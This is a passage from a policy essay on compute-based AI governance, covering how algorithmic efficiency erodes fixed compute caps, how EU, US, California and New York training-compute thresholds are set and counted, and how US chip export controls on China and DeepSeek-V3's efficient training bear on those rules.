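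Selection may distort the estimates too. Some companies have better algorithms than others in any given year, but Ho and colleagues' equation treats them as equal. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Epoch AI accepts that the true growth could be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated. Developers may also tune models to popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

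Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates of three- or fourfold progress a year and argues that they are largely unrelated. Two concern the cost of training, and the third concerns the cost of running a model. The essay attributes the fall in running costs mostly to distillation.

A single figure such as threefold a year is falsely precise. Threefold is a reasonable central estimate for pretraining up to 2023, but very probably too low for a follower in 2025. Tenfold is a fair guess for all of training, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

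### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose a dangerous capability needs R times as much training compute as the cap allows, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, the capability needs only R / g^t times the cap. It comes under the cap when g^t equals R, so:

t = ln R / ln g

The table applies this to a capability that today needs 100 times the compute the cap allows. To keep the best lawful model at the same capability, governments would have to divide the cap by g every year. The last column shows how far this would lower a cap of 10^26 FLOP over five years.

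| Yearly gain (g) | Years until the capability comes under a fixed cap | Cap needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10^21 FLOP |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP |

The lower caps would be very hard to enforce. A consumer graphics card that runs at 10^14 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year, which is more than the five-year cap allows at tenfold progress. Barnett expects limits on compute to become infeasible if a single consumer card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

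Smaller cuts still add time. If governments divide the cap by c each year, the formula becomes t = ln R / ln(g/c). With g = 10, cutting the cap to a third each year extends the two years in the table to 3.8. Halving the initial cap doubles R, which adds only about eight months at g = 3 and under four months at g = 10.

The formula assumes that g stays constant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability growth at the frontier nearly doubled in 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, around the time developers began to build models that reason at length. AI systems that do AI research could raise g much further. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay, gives roughly a 15 percent chance that full automation of this research would bring a 100,000-fold gain in a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 100 times the compute the cap allows would come under the cap in about five months.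 Progress could also slow, because much of the gain from data has come from better selection of the same web pages, which developers can't keep improving indefinitely.

Which g to use in the formula depends on whether someone has already trained a model with the dangerous capability, either before the cap or in violation of it. If so, other developers can copy its methods or train on its outputs, so the catch-up rate applies. If not, developers have to work out the methods themselves, and the frontier rate is the better guide. A cap adopted before anyone reaches the capability should therefore last longer than an identical cap adopted afterwards. With R = 100, it lasts about a year longer under the sixfold frontier estimate than under Scher's overall estimate for catch-up.

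Finally, the formula treats g as independent of the amount of compute. That assumption is probably wrong, in a way that favours caps.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The strongest evidence concerns the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, while a transformer, a design from 2017, processes all the pieces together during training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares how much compute the two kinds needed to reach the same error when trained at several small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy error level and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

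Extrapolating that trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from transformers. A better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplies that gain by 3.7 at that scale. All the other innovations in the calculation multiply it by only 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

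Much of the measured progress came from running a few good methods at ever larger scale, as the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. A cap would end that growth, so rates measured without a cap probably overstate how quickly efficiency would rise under one.

The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Ever larger transformers of one fixed design gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but show no growth when measured against ordinary transformers. A regulator who extrapolated the first figure would predict that a compute cap would erode for years, even if researchers had discovered nothing new.

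However, the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the headline result extends the LSTM trend by about five orders of magnitude in compute, an extrapolation Epoch AI calls heroic. Epoch AI also points out that models improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only in large models. In their experiments with small language models, three compute-independent innovations together gave a 3.5-fold gain. The compute-dependent ones hurt performance at the smaller model size and made little difference at the larger one.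 They estimate from published machine translation results that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain.

Some of these classifications are open to dispute. Sanderson and colleagues treat mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a model for each piece of text, as compute-dependent, while *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counts it as a constant twofold gain. FlashAttention, one of the three innovations behind the 3.5-fold figure, saves time and energy but doesn't reduce the number of operations (FLOP), so it would help a developer with limited chips but not one with a limit on FLOP.

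Josephson, who co-wrote the study, suggests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model built under US export controls, relied heavily on these innovations. Josephson expects limits on hardware to slow progress by making them harder to find and test, since many look useless in small experiments. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of top chips, far more than most independent researchers have.

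His reply suggests that a cap's effect depends on where governments set it. A cap near today's largest runs would still allow very large experiments, and developers could keep using every known method that depends on compute. A much lower cap would also put some existing methods below the scale at which they work well.

Progress may be slower under a cap. Patel and Han argue that many improvements in model design mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such improvements lose much of their value once a rule stops runs from growing. If efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year, as in their experiment, a capability that initially needed 100 times the capped amount of compute would take about ten years to fit under the cap. But that rate excludes post-training and synthetic data (text that AI models generate for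 training), so it is probably too low for a developer who is free to use both.

### Post-training, inference scaling and distillation

Most estimates of algorithmic progress capture these three techniques poorly, because they add capability through compute that the usual counts leave out.

Post-training now includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove its gains for 18 months. OpenAI's models rose from 1.77 to 2.65 on the Rosetta Stone scale between GPT-4o and GPT-5, as much as the whole frontier gained in about a year and a half. If the claim is right, OpenAI kept pace with the industry without a new round of pretraining.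 A cap would have had to cover all training compute, not only pretraining, to count the reinforcement learning.

According to an estimate that Epoch AI cites, early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks by about as much as they would have with ten times as much pretraining compute. Part of that gain comes from using more compute to answer each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, shows this effect more cleanly because users can switch its reasoning on or off. On the index Scher used, it scored 50 with reasoning on and 41 with it off.

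Each further gain of this kind takes more compute than the last. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes accuracy as rising in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, and experiments show the same pattern. If doubling the compute added three points, adding nine would take eight times as much. Qwen3-30B-A3B needed little training, but it takes more compute to run than the model it beat because it writes much longer answers.

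Scher thinks the extra cost matters little for catastrophic risk. He cites a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which most criminals could easily afford. The commenter on his post replied that cost matters for the longer and harder tasks at the edge of what models can do. On those tasks, inference scaling is most helpful to those who already have many chips.

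Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy a capability. An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capability and took 3 percent of the compute to train. But training DistilBERT required a trained BERT, so the two models together took slightly more compute than BERT alone. A cap low enough to prevent BERT's training would also have prevented DistilBERT's.

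All three techniques complicate the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released about six months apart in 2025. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that year that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has published neither figure. GPT-4.5 was a very large model, and many people found it disappointing, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on the Rosetta Stone scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a difference of about what the frontier normally gains in a year.

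A cap between the two models' training compute would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger GPT-5. However, GPT-5 achieved its score with long reasoning, so part of its advantage came from compute that OpenAI spent after training. GPT-5 may also have benefited from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, an earlier reasoning model, from GPT-4.5. If methods or data from that work carried over to GPT-5, the cap would have made GPT-5 harder to build, even though it allowed the final training run.

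## Compute thresholds in law

The main laws that count training compute all set thresholds, not caps, so none of them forbids a large training run.

| Rule | Line | Status in October 2026 | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 | Report training and safety tests to the government |
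| US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion | 10^26 operations | Abandoned in 2025 | Get a licence to export the model's weights |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force | Publish safety information, report serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's |

### Duties above each line

The EU keeps its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The EU left this threshold unchanged when it amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026. The provider of such a model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents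 and protect it against cyberattacks.

These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a recall. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP is not itself a breach.

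Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate a model's total compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. A regulator can therefore learn of a large model well before anyone can test it.

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first American compute threshold. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, point out that the order cited the risk of biological, chemical and cyber weapons but used an input, compute, to decide which models had to be reported. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform more than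 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

In January 2025, the month Biden's order lapsed, the Commerce Department issued a framework that would have extended export controls from chips to the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Within four months, under a new administration, the department announced that it would withdraw the framework.

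California's SB 53, passed that September, applies to developers that have "trained or initiated the training" of a model above 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. All must publish basic information when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must review the plan every year and explain any material change within 30 days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

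The legislature's version of New York's RAISE Act covered models above 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The final version of March 2026 instead uses California's definition of a covered model. It also has two tiers of duties, with the heavier ones for large developers, as Davis Polk explains.

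### What counts as training compute

To apply a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a developer needs to know which operations to count. The Commission's guidelines explain this in the most detail. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A provider can estimate the total from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

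One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia H100 chips, which perform 989 trillion operations per second, at half their peak speed. On those figures, 10,000 chips would take about 23 days to reach the EU's line and 234 days to reach the American one. For many language models, a provider can instead use the design of the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips run faster at lower precision, but a developer can't lower its total just by using less precise arithmetic.

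As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It then makes several exceptions.

| Compute used for | Counts towards the EU line? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including data the developer throws away |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
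| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Research that only teaches people how to train better | No |
| Safety evaluations | No |

Under the rule on private synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. This matters because modern post-training relies heavily on generating many answers and keeping the good ones.

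The exception for distillation instead lowers the count. A provider counts the compute that a teacher model uses to write private training examples, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher. The Commission had practical reasons to leave this out, since the teacher may belong to another company that has never published its compute. Counting it in full would also push many small models over the threshold when they had learned only a little from a large one. Still, this is probably the most important gap in the counting rules, because distillation is one of the main ways developers catch up with little compute.

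The exception for research leaves out algorithmic progress almost by definition. If a company uses a lot of compute on experiments and finds a method that halves the compute it needs to train a model, its reported total falls by half. The model then counts as smaller under the law, although the company has used more compute overall and the model may be better.

None of these totals includes the compute a model uses to answer questions after release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU, US and British approaches and finds that none imposes duties on inference. Ansari writes that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in one design might take only 10^24 in another that runs longer on each answer. That hundredfold saving seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement, and it is ten times the gain estimated for early reasoning models. But even a tenfold saving would bring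 a model from the US threshold down to the EU one.

Regulators also depend on developers to calculate their compute honestly. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, which is reasonable for a run that hasn't finished. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that no government has an independent technical means of checking the figures or confirming that a developer has declared every large run. The naval powers relied on each other's reports of cruiser tonnage in much the same way. One difference is that the Commission can demand documents from a company and fine it for failing to notify.

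### When someone modifies a model

If the original provider keeps training a model after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to its total. A provider whose model starts below the threshold therefore has to track that total and notify the Commission if later training makes it exceed the threshold.

Another company that modifies the model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

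The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. It accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold. But the share of compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, because post-training can add a lot of capability with much less than a third of the original compute. A company that did this would normally have none of a provider's duties.

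California's law sets no such fraction. It counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward the total, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a separate threshold for modified models. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30 percent of the main threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

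### Who can change the number

The legal procedure for changing the EU's compute threshold is fairly simple. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that capability benchmarks should supplement the threshold.

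The Commission has been slow to use this power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing in July 2025 for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and the July text kept the 2023 figure.

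The EU can also exempt individual models above the compute threshold. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, using evidence such as benchmark scores. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures do not support an exemption, because the Commission regards them as managing a systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

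The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results, and the number of users. A very capable model trained with little compute could therefore still come under the strictest rules.

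American law offers fewer ways to adjust the threshold. Biden's order let the Commerce Department replace the 10^26 figure, and SB 1047 would have let a new state agency reset it from 2027. SB 53 leaves the decision to the legislature, which receives yearly recommendations from a state department. The RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but the statute itself sets the number. Neither state can designate a model below the threshold, as the EU can.

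### Two ways for a fixed line to fail

The Commission's December 2024 explanation of the EU threshold, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, said that only a handful of companies were making models with systemic risk. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. These counts are rough. Far fewer models had passed 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025. Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, among the first.

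*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will have exceeded each compute threshold by the end of 2028. The 90 percent intervals are 103 to 306 models for 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 for 10^26. The paper also considers a relative threshold, covering any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. This would cover 14 to 16 models each year.

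A fixed threshold covers more models as training budgets grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. Training compute is growing about fourfold a year, so this tenfold increase would offset only about 20 months of growth.

Meanwhile the same line misses capable models that developers train cheaply. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the Commission's formula, that gives:

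6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. The figure leaves out any compute DeepSeek used to generate training data. DeepSeek then built a reasoning model, R1, from V3 with comparatively little extra training. In January 2025, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, one of the best models at the time, on mathematics and programming benchmarks.

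A regulator who wants to cover only the largest models has to raise the compute threshold as compute budgets grow, while one who wants to cover every model with a given dangerous ability has to lower it as training becomes more efficient. A single threshold can't serve both purposes. If budgets grow fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, a threshold that began at 10^25 FLOP would, after two years, have to be 1.6 × 10^26 for the first purpose and 1.1 × 10^24 for the second.

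Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold therefore depends on the law's purpose. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time, so a higher threshold fits its aim. California's law is about an absolute amount of harm, and 50 deaths are just as serious however much other models improve. If training a model that could help cause those deaths comes to take less compute, California would need a lower threshold.

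The researcher Sara Hooker goes further and rejects the assumption behind any compute threshold. As Ansari summarises her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and does not always run in the same direction, and training compute does not reflect how people use a model after training. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe building on existing models as a workaround. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by counting the compute used to train the reused weights.

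Gupta and Reddie make the broader objection that some useful systems need hardly any compute. They point to the Ukrainian military, which uses models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware. The example shows that compute is a bad guide to military usefulness. It is weaker as a criticism of the threshold laws, because they cover only models that can do many different tasks, so a narrow military model would fall outside them wherever the threshold was set.

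### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute as a first filter, followed by closer assessment, partly because a developer can calculate it cheaply before a model exists. Despite his criticism, Ansari also considers thresholds useful for initial screening, but insufficient to govern a model after training.

The EU's system follows this pattern fairly closely. Crossing the threshold leads to notification and evaluation, and the provider can contest the result. The argument is convincing for models that the threshold covers unnecessarily, because a company with an ordinary model loses some time and money, and the Commission may release it from the extra duties.

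Designation works less well for models below the compute threshold. No one has to notify the Commission about them, so it must learn of their abilities some other way before it can designate them. It may learn from public benchmarks or users' reports, but usually only after release, too late for the early warning that made compute an attractive measure. The internal note that made the threshold review a priority for 2026 gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which the Commission would need to designate a capable model below the threshold.

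This is a reason to set a filter's threshold too low rather than too high, as long as the duties just above it are light. Notification and basic tests might be enough at 10^25 FLOP, with heavier duties for models that do well on the tests. Raising the threshold to spare companies paperwork would also deprive the regulator of an early look at models between the old threshold and the new one. Current EU rules make this trade-off harder, because a model just above the threshold faces the full set of duties unless its provider wins an exemption.

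The Commission already uses a lower compute threshold more loosely. For models that generate language, or make images or video from text, its guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that the model is general-purpose, but the classification ultimately depends on what the model can do. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the rules if it can do nothing else, while a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is covered if it can handle a wide range of tasks.

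### Regulating developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating each model that crosses a compute threshold. The law could apply to companies whose annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a set amount. A regulator would then examine a company's safety practices as a whole, including its security, its experiments and its internal use of unreleased models.

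A threshold based on a company's total spending has a clear advantage over one based on training compute. If a better algorithm lets a company train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the model may fall below a compute threshold. But the company is likely to spend the savings on more research, so a spending threshold would still cover it. A spending threshold could also reflect the inference compute, failed experiments and teacher models that the EU leaves out of its compute count.

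A spending test can miss a small company that builds something dangerous, especially if the company starts from a model that someone else paid to train. The test would cover the original model's developer but might not cover the small company. It would also cover large companies whose AI work carries little risk, unless the law combined it with some measure of what they build.

California and New York have adopted part of the idea by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. But revenue is a weaker test than spending, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a very large model and still avoid those duties. Both states also kept a compute threshold, so a company with $10 billion in revenue has no duties as a frontier developer if its largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, however capable that model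 is.

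## Chip export controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Unlike the threshold laws, which allow training at any size, these controls are meant to keep hardware from a rival, so they are the closest thing yet to a test of a compute cap. But the United States imposed them without China's agreement and accepted no limit on its own chips. China has no duty to report the chips it holds and has a strong reason to find substitutes. An agreed cap would bind both countries and count chips from every maker.

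For their first three years, the controls limited the properties of each chip, mainly its speed. Chinese companies could buy as many chips below the limits as they could afford.

### The 2022 limits and the chips built to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, writes the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted a chip only if it met two conditions at once:

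- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes (GB) per second or more
- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more

Multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds at different precisions comparable, because a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB per second.

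Link speed matters because a large model does not fit on one chip. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly pass results to each other, so a slow link leaves them waiting.

The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one. It cut the A100's links to 400 GB per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to the faster H100, creating the H800. Nvidia designed both chips to fit the rule, as navies had designed cruisers to fit treaty limits, and neither chip lost any speed on the arithmetic used in AI training.

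| Chip | Speed × bits | Links, GB per second | Memory speed, GB per second | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Until autumn 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 | Until autumn 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 | Until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Until April 2025, later under licence |
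| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 | Under licence from 2026 |

### The 2023 revision and the H20

A year later the government tightened the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that officials had learned of unrestricted chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the condition on links and restricted any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP, the same product of speed and bits as before) of 4,800 or more. That ended sales of the A800 and H800.

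A limit on TPP alone would have let buyers combine many smaller chips, so the bureau added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also fell under the main restriction if its density was 5.92 or more. Below that was a lighter tier, in which exporters had to notify the bureau before selling to China. It covered chips with:

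- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Suppose a company makes a chip with a TPP of 1,650, three of which together slightly exceed 4,800. The chip stays out of both tiers only if its density is below 3.2, so its area must be more than 516 square millimetres. Three such chips take up over 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, compared with 826 for one A100. Buyers could still combine these chips, but they would pay for much more silicon.

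Nvidia responded with the H20, which RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026) describes as a chip developed specifically for China. It avoided both tiers because its TPP of 2,368 was just under 2,400 and its density of about 2.9 was under 3.2.

The H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, which made it much worse for training. But it kept the H100's full link speed and had faster memory. The 2023 rule did not restrict memory speed. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 was therefore good at inference, which became more important as developers turned to inference scaling and reinforcement learning.

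### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The government allowed sales again that summer. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much stronger H200, in return for a 25 percent cut for the government. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's effort to become independent of American suppliers.

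The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB per second, the bureau now reviews applications case by case rather than presuming denial. AMD's MI325X, which the rule gives as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit an existing product. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and exports must not delay orders from American customers. Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. This was the first rule in the series to limit the number of chips.

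The Chinese government then limited imports of the chips that Washington had approved. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reported in May 2026 that ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s, apparently each, but had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, though several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

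The stored chips would have added substantially to China's supply. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, its main AI chip, in 2026. The H200 is faster, so the chips in Hong Kong had more total processing power than Huawei's planned 910C output for that year. Any shortage in late 2026 was therefore partly Beijing's choice, which makes that year a poor test of American export limits.

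### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours and cost about $5.5 million, and that V3 matched or exceeded GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier, after training it for about 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3.

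Training V3 took fewer chip-hours than training Llama mostly because it took fewer operations. Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters for each of about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, that comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, between 11 and 12 times V3's total. DeepSeek's chips ran slightly slower than Meta's, averaging about 330 trillion operations per second each, compared with about 340 trillion.

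Most of that saving came from mixture of experts. V3 divides most of its 671 billion parameters into small networks called experts. In most layers, 8 of 256 experts process each token, along with one more that processes every token. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares V3's efficiency to that of an ordinary model with 30 to 40 billion parameters.

This design requires chips to exchange a lot of data, because the experts for one token may be on different machines. The H800's slow links made this exchange harder. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a schedule called DualPipe, which lets chips work on one batch of data while they exchange results from another. DeepSeek also sent each token to no more than four machines. It used a new method to spread work evenly among the experts, since chips with rarely used experts would otherwise sit idle.

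Three other choices also helped:

- DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which probably made up for time lost to communication.
- V3 learned to predict more than one upcoming token at a time, so it got more out of the same text.
- V3 compresses the record it keeps of earlier text, which saves memory, mainly when it answers questions.

Mixture of experts would help under a cap on either chips or FLOP, while DualPipe and 8-bit arithmetic help only when chips are scarce.

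### What the comparison leaves out

The 2.788 million hours in DeepSeek's report cover only the training of the final model, not earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had already tried V3's main design ideas in the previous model, V2. The $5.5 million is what renting the chips would have cost at about $2 per chip-hour, so it also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, but SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including the versions made for China.

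V3 may also have benefited from other companies' compute. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models for distillation. DeepSeek later acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with answers from OpenAI models, but said it had not added them deliberately. Nobody outside the company can say how much this helped. DeepSeek also distilled one of its own reasoning models into V3, which also took compute.

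Llama is a poor baseline too. Meta chose a design that used every parameter for every token to keep training stable, so the model does not show how efficient American companies could be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He judged that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the usual rate of progress. Amodei has an interest in this conclusion because he supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek. Still, a fivefold saving over about half a year would be fast but not extraordinary by the estimates for catch-up progress.

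### Whether scarcity drove the efficiency

One interpretation is that the controls were self-defeating because they forced DeepSeek to become efficient. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. Some of its engineering also looks like a direct response to the controls, since a company with full-speed H100s would have had less reason to work so hard on communication between chips.

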